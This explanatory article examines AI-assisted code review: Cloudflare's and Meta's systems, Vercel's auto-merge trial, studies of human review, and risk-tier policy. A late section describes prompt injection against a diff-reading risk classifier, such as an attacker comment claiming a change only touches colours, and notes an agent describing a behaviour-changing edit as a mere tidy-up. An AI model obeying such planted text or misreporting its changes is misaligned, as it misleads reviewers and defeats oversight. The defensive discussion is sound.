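Cloudflare first gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model returned many vague suggestions, such as adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare now runs up to seven reviewers, each with a narrow subject such as security, performance or documentation. Their prompts also list what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

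A coordinating agent, running a stronger model, then merges duplicate findings and drops speculative ones. It reads the source code to check uncertain findings. When the author pushes a fix, the system reviews the change again with access to its earlier findings.

In its first month, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19, less than a tenth of the lowest price Anthropic gives. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of changes, a figure Cloudflare is proud of. However, they seldom have anything to override, because the system favours approval and lets through changes with a single warning.

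Cloudflare admits that its reviewers struggle with timing-dependent faults, effects on other systems and the reasons behind a design. It built the system for its own use but runs it partly on services it sells, so neither company is a disinterested source.

### Why comment counts don't measure faults caught

Neither company reports how many faults its reviewers missed. Suppose 10 of 100 pull requests each contain one serious fault. One reviewer comments on 16 pull requests and finds 9 of the faults, while another comments on 54 and finds 4. By Anthropic's measure, the second reviewer looks more than three times as useful because it comments on more pull requests, even though it finds fewer faults.

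The number of comments depends on both the agent and its instructions. In Caridad's tests, Codex posted one or two comments per review and Claude seven or eight. GPT-5.5 once identified a deadlock, where two processes block each other forever, but left it out of its review. Asking it for seven to ten comments raised the share of known bugs it reported. The same request could make a weaker reviewer pad its list.

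Counts can also include minor and repeated findings. Cloudflare recorded 159,103 findings in the month, but in its breakdown by reviewer, about 55% were suggestions and only 5% were critical. The system must repeat any unfixed finding at each new review, and changes went through 2.7 reviews on average, so the total may include the same fault several times.

Anthropic's figure of less than 1% marked incorrect has a similar weakness, because it excludes any wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking. By contrast, Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from reviewing agents.

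A team can measure a reviewer by having it review old changes, some of which later caused a known fault and some of which have run for months without trouble. The team then records the share of faulty changes the reviewer catches and the share of sound ones it objects to. The reviewer must not see the later fixes, so the team has to remove them from the project history. The test will still miss faults that nobody has noticed. A team can plant extra faults to enlarge the sample, but these are often easier to find than real ones.

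## How much do human reviewers still catch?

A team could also test its human reviewers on old changes, but this would measure only how well they find faults. Reviewers also spread knowledge of the code, so that several people can explain it, repair it and build on it.

Finding defects has long been a smaller part of code review than people assume. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises two studies at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird found that developers wanted review mainly to catch defects, but most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors.

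Human reviewers do find some bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,639 threads of human review comments from open-source projects, after removing automated, very short and rejected ones. Of these threads, 865, or one in ten, identified a real bug.

### The old limits on size and speed

The best-known figures on how much code a reviewer can read come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes the 2006 results, which cover 2,500 reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a diff passed 200 lines. The article recommends a maximum of 400 lines, read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000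 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Smart Bear, which sold the review tool that Cisco used, ran the study. The study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the limits are a reasonable rule of thumb but don't show what share of defects a careful reviewer catches.

In about 15% of the study's reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes had made reviewers less critical. The researchers read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. The finding matters more now that agents can write the notes, because a person may not have reread the code.

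### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of human review under pressure from agents. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had reached that goal and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

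| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Active reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| With only a silent approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

A silent approval is one that the reviewer gives without commenting. The share of pull requests approved silently hardly changed, but each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

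On these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled.

Reviewers probably did not read all the extra changes as carefully as before, or they would have commented on more of them, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing. Diff size was not the main problem. The median grew from 35 lines to 61, still far below the Cisco limit.

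The company also did not make thorough review faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume surged. The company kept up with the higher volume by letting more changes skip thorough review.

### What flat revert rates show

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise among developers who adopted AI tools. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

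This is good evidence against a flood of changes that broke something obvious. It says much less about faults that reviewers missed. Suppose a share *q* of merged changes is wrong, people notice a fraction *d* of those, and they undo a fraction *u* of the ones they notice instead of patching them. The revert rate is then

*q* × *d* × *u*

The revert rate is 1% if 4% of changes are wrong, people notice half of those, and they undo half of the ones they notice. It is still 1% if the wrong share doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter and still undo half of those. The share that people notice might well fall when fewer of them read the code, although users and monitoring systems also expose many faults.

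If the volume of changes triples and the error rate stays constant, the number of wrong changes also triples. The researchers warn that growing volume dilutes the revert share, and that neither of their measures captures incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without data from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

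Automated review expanded over the same period, so even if the flat rate means quality held up, bots may have caught the problems human reviewers used to catch.

### Review rates at 224 AI organisations

One company may be unusual, but public code shows a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

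People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in 2024. For pull requests with detected AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated that gap.

The weighting matters because a few prolific developers can dominate a pooled figure. Suppose nine developers each submit 10 AI-written changes, of which colleagues review 8, and a tenth submits 100, of which colleagues review 60. The pooled review rate is 69% (132 of 190), but the average of the ten developers' rates is 78%. The gap in the real data therefore seems to come mostly from who submitted the changes, and there is little sign that reviewers skip a change because AI wrote it.

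The accounts that submit the most changes get the least human review. The study treated 42 accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter as automated "fleets". People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but under 30% at the lowest point of the later period. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for the rest, some of which probably contained undetected AI-written code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments across that much more code, the rate would fall to about 35%, so they may be writing as many comments as before.

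### Growing trust or fading attention?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

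The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the same reviewers who began approving more also began commenting less. This argument is not strong, since an approval naturally needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, and the study did not measure code quality.

### What reviewers say about the work

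For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The table gives answers from those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived. The remaining respondents were neutral.

| Compared with before AI-assisted authoring | Yes, or more often | No, or less often |
|---|---|---|
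| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Diffs are too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |
| Reviews feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |

Descriptions have improved, but authors are less able to answer questions about what they submitted (fourth and fifth rows). One interviewee often finds speculative extras in AI-written changes, asks about them, and learns that the author didn't mean to include them. Another used to read trusted colleagues' code less closely, but now reviews every change as carefully as an intern's, because the author's name no longer indicates how much thought went into it.

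Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this missing reasoning, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", which the reviewer has to make up for. Even a correct change can have a lot of it.

Automated reviewers have not clearly reduced the work of human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up. People under pressure may be more likely to use these tools, which would hide any benefit. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

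A smaller survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, supports the same conclusion. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports that 45% of the 377 respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as human-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey.

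### The case that little is being lost

Much mandatory review was a formality before agents arrived. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 61% of pull requests already went through without a written human comment. Monperrus argues that agents make review even more of a formality, because their code looks right and passes its tests, and people don't have enough time to check it properly. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review routine changes, while humans still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person. Companies such as Meta and Vercel already waive human review for some changes.

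Agents can also find many of the faults. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 open-source changes with known bugs. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, counting only its top five comments. It also identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge. The second result is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the change received.

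These results don't show that agents are better reviewers overall. By design, people had caught every bug in one group and none in the other, and nobody knows how many bugs of each kind a typical project has. The agent also missed a fifth of what people had caught, and agents did considerably worse on private code from one large company. The benchmark did not count false alarms, which were common in BOBA.

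### The case that understanding goes first

The best argument for keeping people involved in review is that it helps the team understand its system, even if people find no more bugs than agents do. A team can lose that understanding while every measure of faults still looks good. It may not notice until something fails in a way no agent can diagnose, or someone has to decide whether a requested feature is safe to add.

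There is some evidence for the early stages of this. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues hesitated to automate review because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned without it.

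Responsibility also becomes less clear. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it, so more than a third chose neither.

But most of this evidence is opinion, and none of the studies of review tested what reviewers knew about the code. The most relevant survey question, on understanding the codebase, gave no clear result. The evidence for a decline in mentoring is much stronger.

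### Data that would settle it

Revert rates can't decide between these views, because both predict that the rates will stay flat for some time.

A direct test of how well human reviewers find faults would take a random sample of changes that agents and tests had accepted and give each a slow, careful human review. The sample must be random because teams normally send their riskiest changes to people. If 1% of such changes contain a serious fault and a careful reader finds half of those faults, 1,000 reviews of 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours and find five faults. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm the five faults would have done.

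Teams can also trace later bugs to the changes that introduced them and compare changes that had different levels of review. Yang and colleagues traced bugs by finding which change had last touched the lines that a fix altered. This method makes many mistakes, and a model checking 1,168 of these links rejected more than a third. Most companies would first have to collect the data, as only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

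Whether people understand the work they are responsible for has to be tested separately. Bodkin and colleagues propose that they explain it to independent auditors at short notice and without help from AI. If a quarter of all work would fail such an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The audits were designed for leading AI companies, and nobody has tried them yet. A software team could run a smaller version on changes that a human reviewed with comments, approved without comment or did not review, and also record how long people take to diagnose faults in each group.

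If careful reviews find few extra faults, and people can explain and repair unreviewed code as well as reviewed code, most of the lost review was a formality. Worse explanations and slower repairs would mean that the loss of review is already doing harm, even if the rate of reverts hasn't changed.

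## How deep should review go for a given level of risk?

Coding agents can produce more changes than people can read closely, so teams have to choose which ones to review in depth. Without a policy, risk seems to have little influence on that choice. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compared pull requests that changed only application code with similar ones that also changed infrastructure, such as server settings. Colleagues reviewed 73.4% of the human-written pull requests that changed infrastructure and 72.2% of those that didn't. For agents' pull requests, infrastructure changes had no consistent effect on review.

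Some companies now sort changes into risk tiers, and all changes in a tier must pass the same checks and approvals.

### When a review is worth its cost

The risk of a change depends on the chance that it contains a serious fault, the harm the fault would do, and how fast somebody would notice and undo it. Speed matters because much of the harm builds up over time:

*H* = *hT* + *F*

Here *h* is the loss per hour, *T* is the number of hours until someone undoes the fault, and *F* is the loss that undoing it can't repair. If a broken checkout page costs a shop $5,000 an hour and stays broken for ten hours, *H* is $50,000.

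Let *p* be the chance that a serious fault remains after the earlier checks, and *c* the share of such faults that a further review would catch. Without the review, the expected loss is *pH*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *c*)*pH* plus the cost of the review, *K*. The review is therefore worth adding when

*p* × *H* × *c* > *K*

Suppose a change to the checkout page has a 1% chance of a serious fault that would cost $50,000, and a reviewer catches 30% of such faults. The review is worth 1% × $50,000 × 30% = $150. If it takes 45 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $75, so the team should do it. For a documentation edit with a 0.1% chance of causing $200 of harm, the same review is worth six cents.

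All of these figures are invented, and a real team's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Even poor estimates are enough to tell $150 from six cents, but cases in between are harder to judge.

Faster recovery can replace review. If monitoring and an automatic rollback cut the ten hours to one, *H* falls to $5,000 and the review is worth only $15. Faster recovery doesn't help with harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked password file or money sent to the wrong account.

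*c* must refer to faults that earlier checks missed. A second reviewer who finds only what the first one found adds almost nothing, however good.

Agents' reviews are cheap enough that they can be worth running on changes that don't justify a person's time. Cloudflare's system costs an average of $0.20 for a trivial change and $1.68 for one that gets all its specialised reviewers. If the $1.68 review caught only 5% of the remaining serious faults, it would pay for itself once *pH* exceeded about $34, compared with $250 for the human review in the example. An agent's review costs more than this in practice, though, because somebody has to deal with its false alarms.

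Human review is limited by reviewers' time as well as by its price. The 100 people surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) spent a median of about three hours a week on code review, enough for four 45-minute reviews. If more than four changes a week pass the test above, the reviewer should start with the ones where an hour of review is worth most.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to assign tiers is with rules based on file paths, operations and size. Cloudflare gives a change its full set of reviewing agents if it touches more than 50 files or any file whose path suggests security. Otherwise, a change of up to 10 lines in up to 20 files counts as trivial, one of up to 100 lines gets an intermediate review, and anything else gets the full set. Developers can predict which tier a change will get, and an agent can't alter the tier by what it writes in a comment.

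These rules are cautious. About 60% of the reviews in the system's first month were full ones.

Path rules can be too broad. Meta used to have experts list risky paths and block changes to them during code freezes, when developers may not release most changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains that the lists needed constant upkeep, reflected the experts' impressions of risk, and blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a listed file.

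The size of a change is an even weaker guide. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues trained models to recognise commits that had caused incidents at Amazon's Prime Video. A model that used only the amount of change, such as lines added and files touched, had an F1 score of 0.565, compared with 0.809 for one that used only the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions were nested. Adding the amount of change to the other features made no real difference. This counts against the suggestion in *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) that teams might require review only above a certain number of files or lines.

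### A model trained on past incidents

Meta replaced its path lists with a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. The first version was a logistic regression with about a dozen inputs, including whether the file had been involved in an earlier incident, how many people had edited it, and how often the author had landed changes before. For a later version, Meta fine-tuned a language model on its own diffs, labelled by whether each had caused an incident.

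Abreu and colleagues tested both models on 181,052 diffs from July to October 2023, 305 of which had caused incidents. They had trained the models only on earlier diffs. The table shows the share of incidents that Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest diffs.

| Diffs held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
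| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

With the language model's ranking, a diff in the riskiest 5% has about a 0.9% chance of causing an incident, compared with 0.04% for one in the safest half. If an incident costs $50,000 and human review catches 30% of them, a review would be worth about $130 in the riskiest group and $6 in the safest half. The score is therefore good enough to direct reviewers, even though more than 99% of the diffs in the riskiest group would cause no incident. The safest half still contained 11.5% of the incidents, or about 35.

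Meta (2025) reports that the score let developers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal effect on production.

Few companies have enough incidents to train such a model. Meta's training data included 1,981, while a small company may have a dozen. The patterns also change over time, so the model needs retraining. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites a 2018 study by McIntosh and Kamei, who called the changes that lead to later fixes a moving target. Meta also reports that configuration changes cause many incidents, and it has had to build separate models for those changes.

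Incident history can be a misleading guide to which changes can skip review. People normally reviewed the diffs in that history, so a model trained on it learns which changes cause incidents despite review. A class of changes may look safe only because reviewers kept catching its faults.

### A language model that reads the diff

A general-purpose language model needs no incident history and can be in use within days, but it seems to predict incidents poorly, at least without further training. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six labelled examples and compared it with their best trained model on 2,980 Prime Video commits. Both caught about 78% of the 149 commits that had caused incidents. But only 16% of the commits Claude flagged had caused incidents, compared with 93% for the trained model. At these rates, reviewers would have to check about 740 commits with Claude and about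 130 with the trained model.

The trained model's figure probably overstates its performance. The researchers split the commits at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from commits made after those it judged. On public data from Apache projects, 69% of the commits it flagged were risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind current models.

It is much easier to recognise what a change is about than to predict whether it will fail. The hosting company Vercel uses one of Google's Gemini models to label each pull request as high or low risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the model labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. Each assessment costs about five cents.

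Even so, roughly one security or data change in 13 gets the wrong label. The model must quote evidence from the diff before giving a label, and it chooses "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. This keeps the label tied to the code, but a change will also be labelled "low" if the model doesn't recognise its danger.

### Combining the methods

Rules and models fail in different ways, so using both makes sense. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a design proposal, has an agent rate the risk of each change as low, medium, high or critical. Fixed rules set a minimum rating for sensitive areas. Changes to login code or database structure are at least high, and changes to encryption or payments are critical. The final rating is the higher of the two, so the agent can raise a rating above the minimum but can't lower it below.

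In this proposal, the risk level is only information for reviewers, and the agent assesses each change once. A team that uses the level to decide who must approve a change has to repeat the assessment after every new commit. Otherwise, an author could get a low rating for a spelling correction and then add a change to the payment code.

The table below shows one possible set of tiers for the shop in the earlier examples. It draws on GitLab's minimum levels and on the risk zones in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a proposal for open-source projects.

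| Tier | Typical changes | Checks before merging | Required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, comments, page styling | Build, existing tests, static analysis, short agent review | None, but a person reads a random sample |
| Medium | New tests, internal tools, minor settings | The same, with a full clean-diff review by an agent | One developer who did not request the change |
| High | Core logic such as delivery prices, database structure, servers, edits to existing tests | The same, plus hidden tests and a rehearsed way to undo the change | The owner of that code, who did not request the change |
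| Critical | Login, payments, encryption, new packages, CI definitions, the tier rules themselves | The same, plus attacks on the changed code | Two people, including a security specialist |

A change belongs to the highest tier that any part of it reaches. This gives authors another reason to keep each diff to one purpose, because a styling fix in the same diff as a payment change has to wait for the security specialist.

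Companies disagree about how risky test changes are. Vercel counts them as low risk, while Meta excludes some automated test changes from automatic approval. The table separates new tests from edits to existing ones because an edit can remove a check the team relied on.

A project's size is not a safe basis for its tier. *Code Review That Scales*, a guide to choosing review depth, gives the example of a small internal tool that holds a credential able to change production data. The code that uses this credential needs closer review than the rest of the tool.

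### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta has the largest documented system for landing changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which puts each diff through several stages.

1. RADAR identifies the source of the diff. It may be a person, a program that makes the same fixed edit in many places, a bulk edit written by a language model, or a "runbook". A runbook is a stored prompt that tells Meta's maintenance agent how to do one kind of task, such as deleting unused code.
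2. Eligibility rules remove diffs that touch open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, or code that requires extra reviewers. A runbook must have gone 60 days without an incident, with few reverts and few rejections by people. Human authors must meet conditions on their role and experience, and belong to an on-call rota.
3. RADAR compares the Diff Risk Score with a threshold for that source.
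4. A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as formatting or added logging, or risky ones, such as a logic error. It approves the diff only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. Fixed checks, including CI, have to pass.
6. An automated diff then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes can land it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, no review is needed at all.

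A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. The thresholds are percentiles, so a threshold of P20 admits only the 20% of diffs with the lowest risk scores.

| Source of the diff | Usual threshold | Does a language model read each diff? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edit that Meta approved in advance | None | No |
| Human author | P5 | Yes |
| Automated source without special approval | P20 | Yes |
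| Runbook with a strong safety record | P50 | Yes |

People face the strictest threshold, probably partly because a runbook repeats one narrow task and builds up a record, while a person's next diff could be anything. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the score for automated diffs and relies on the language model's review.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 (62%). At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. The diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and led to incidents a fiftieth as often.

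### Why one fiftieth is not the effect of RADAR

RADAR selects low-risk diffs, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. The earlier test of the Diff Risk Score suggests this effect is large, since the riskier half of diffs caused nearly eight times as many incidents as the safer half even though Meta reviewed both the same way. RADAR also filters by source, track record and type of edit, and much of what it lands is routine maintenance. These filters could account for the whole difference.

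Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random and that the figures are not causal estimates. They also calculate the rates over all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land. The results show that Meta can identify a very large group of diffs that seldom cause incidents, but not how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented in that group.

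A footnote in the paper is more relevant to that question. Experts examined every incident and seem, from the wording, to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. The experts were Meta's own staff and were judging in hindsight.

The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff, which is impossible, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Human-reviewed diffs may have taken 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it would be 70%. The reported 35% reduction in the median time diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review is at least possible.

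### A randomised trial on the riskiest diffs

Meta has better evidence about adding review for the riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a five-week trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. They randomly assigned diffs to either the normal process or the normal process plus an extra, recommended reviewer. In the second group, authors who tried to land a diff without addressing the risk saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

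The extra reviewer led to 6% more comments and 13% more abandoned diffs. The number of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while the time from publication to landing rose by only 0.45%.

These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure incidents. A lower score might mean that authors made their diffs safer, or only that they made changes that lower the score without reducing risk. Authors could also clear the warning with a plan for switching the change off if it failed. This is sensible under the rule above because it reduces *H* even if the reviewer finds nothing.

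A high risk score is more useful if it tells the reviewer where to look. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the two hunks that most influenced the model's score. In 53.85% of cases, the highlights contained the lines that caused the outage, and they covered only 26.28% of the changed lines on average. A reviewer who read only the highlights would still have missed the cause in nearly half of the cases.

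### Vercel's experiment

Vercel's largest repository, which contains the company's website, documentation and customer dashboards, gets more than 400 pull requests a week. Every one used to need a person's approval. The average wait from ready-for-review to merge was 29 hours, yet 52% of approvals came without a comment.

Vercel's low-risk label covers styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and switched-off features. The high-risk label covers login, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is high risk, and a change to any path with a designated owner needs human review.

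Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the model only labelled changes, while engineers spent about three weeks improving its prompt. It then posted its reasoning on each pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. Finally, low-risk changes could merge with the agent's approval alone. Vercel would have stopped the experiment if reverts had exceeded 5.1%, three times their usual rate, if rollbacks had exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team had turned against it.

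Setting the limits in advance was good practice, but the limit on reverts was loose. Low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of 0.39%, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted 13 times as often and still stayed under the 5.1% limit.

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people chose to review anyway. Across the whole repository, 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours.

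Vercel's conclusion that skipping review "made no measurable difference" is accurate, but the 671 changes that skipped it are too few to rule out a small difference. If their true revert rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no reverts is (1 − *r*)^671, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds 0.45%. Seeing none therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the reviewed group's rate of 0.39%, which would produce no reverts about 7% of the time.

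Serious incidents are even harder to rule out. If they occurred at 0.17%, the average rate in Meta's test data, there would be a 32% chance of seeing none in 671 changes. To show that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, Vercel would need about 30,000 changes without an incident, which would take two and a half years at the current pace of unreviewed merges.

The two groups also differed from the start, because engineers decided which low-risk changes to have reviewed. They may have picked the ones that worried them.

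Only one rollback during the experiment involved an incident. A change to how the site redirects visitors caused it. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. The label was right, but it didn't help the reviewer find the fault. One case is too few to say how often this happens.

Some signs suggest that reviewers used the time they saved on high-risk changes. They got to large high-risk changes in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the model's comments may have prompted some of those concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little or no scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. Vercel also sells the agent it used.

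### Small changes with large effects

A very short change can do serious harm, like the one wrong character in the shop's delivery rule or the one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks. Cloudflare classes a ten-line change as trivial unless its file path looks related to security.

The best way to set a change's risk tier is by what the code can affect. GitLab proposes counting how many other services depend on the changed code, so that three lines in a shared library can be rated riskier than a 50-file rename. Rules can also flag dangerous operations anywhere in the code, such as deleting records, sending money or changing permissions. These rules only catch operations that somebody thought of in advance, which is a good reason to have a model read the diff as well.

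### Many low-risk changes

Having many low-risk changes is not a reason to review them, because the total cost of review grows along with the total risk. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, each with a 0.01% chance of a fault that costs $50,000. It should expect one such fault. Reviewing all 10,000 changes would cost $750,000 and save an average of $15,000.

This calculation fails when the same mistake occurs many times. A flawed runbook can introduce the same fault in hundreds of places before anyone notices, and the harm may grow faster than the number of copies. Meta therefore limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day. A team can also treat a batch of similar edits as one large change and have a person read the prompt and a few of the results before the rest go ahead.

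Several low-risk changes can also add up to a dangerous one. An agent might add a new payment feature in five pull requests, each low risk because the feature is switched off. A sixth then turns the feature on by changing one setting. That change should get the risk tier of all the code it activates, and the reviewer needs to see that code as well as the one-line diff.

### Text that misleads the classifier

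A model that reads a diff also reads any text an attacker has put there, such as a comment that the change affects only colours. An agent can copy such text from a web page or a package without its user knowing. Even without an attacker, an agent can mislead Vercel's model, which also reads the title and description. An agent that accidentally changes what the code does while tidying it will describe the change there as only a tidy-up.

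Vercel limits the damage in several ways. The model can't run anything and can only choose between two labels. Software removes invisible characters from the text before the model sees it, and changes by unknown contributors never get automatic approval. Three test attacks must fail before each new version goes live. If the model returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person for review.

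Vercel admits that no defence is complete, and cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which 12 published defences failed against 71% to 100% of attacks. The worst case is a high-risk change labelled low-risk, which is more dangerous than the one Vercel describes, where a single low-risk change gets approved. Only the fixed rules would stop a mislabelled change, and they protect only the paths that somebody has listed. A team can also withhold the change's title and description from the model, as in a clean-diff review.

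### Tiers that widen over time

Each month with few problems makes it tempting to let more changes through. Meta raised one of RADAR's thresholds from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues report that reverts and incidents stayed low. They don't give separate rates for before and after the change, so the effect of raising the threshold is unknown. They also report the approval rate only for after the change, when it was 60.31%.

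A tier can admit riskier code even if nobody changes the threshold. P50 always admits the safest half of diffs, so if agents start to produce riskier code across the board, that half gets riskier too. A limit on the estimated chance of an incident would avoid this problem, provided the team keeps checking the estimates against actual incidents.

Teams should decide in advance what evidence would justify widening a tier or narrowing it again. RADAR does part of this automatically by making a runbook ineligible if it causes an incident.

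### Disasters too rare to count

Revert rates are almost no help in judging the risk of the worst outcomes. Suppose one low-tier change in 100,000 exposes customer data at a cost of $30 million. The expected harm is $300 per change, so a review that catches 30% of such faults is worth $90, more than the $75 it costs. Yet a team that skipped this review would have a 74% chance of merging 30,000 changes without a single exposure, and its excellent figures would hide the fact that skipping review was the wrong policy.

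Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the team has to limit the harm instead. Low-tier code shouldn't be able to reach customer data or payment systems, and it should go to a few users before everyone else. If a team can't enforce these limits for part of its software, changes to that part shouldn't be in the lowest tier, however good their record.

### Random audits of the lowest tier

The most useful safeguard is to keep reviewing a small random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip review. CI should choose the sample, so that neither the agent nor the developer can predict which changes a person will read. The reviewer checks whether each change was in the right tier and whether it contains a serious fault.

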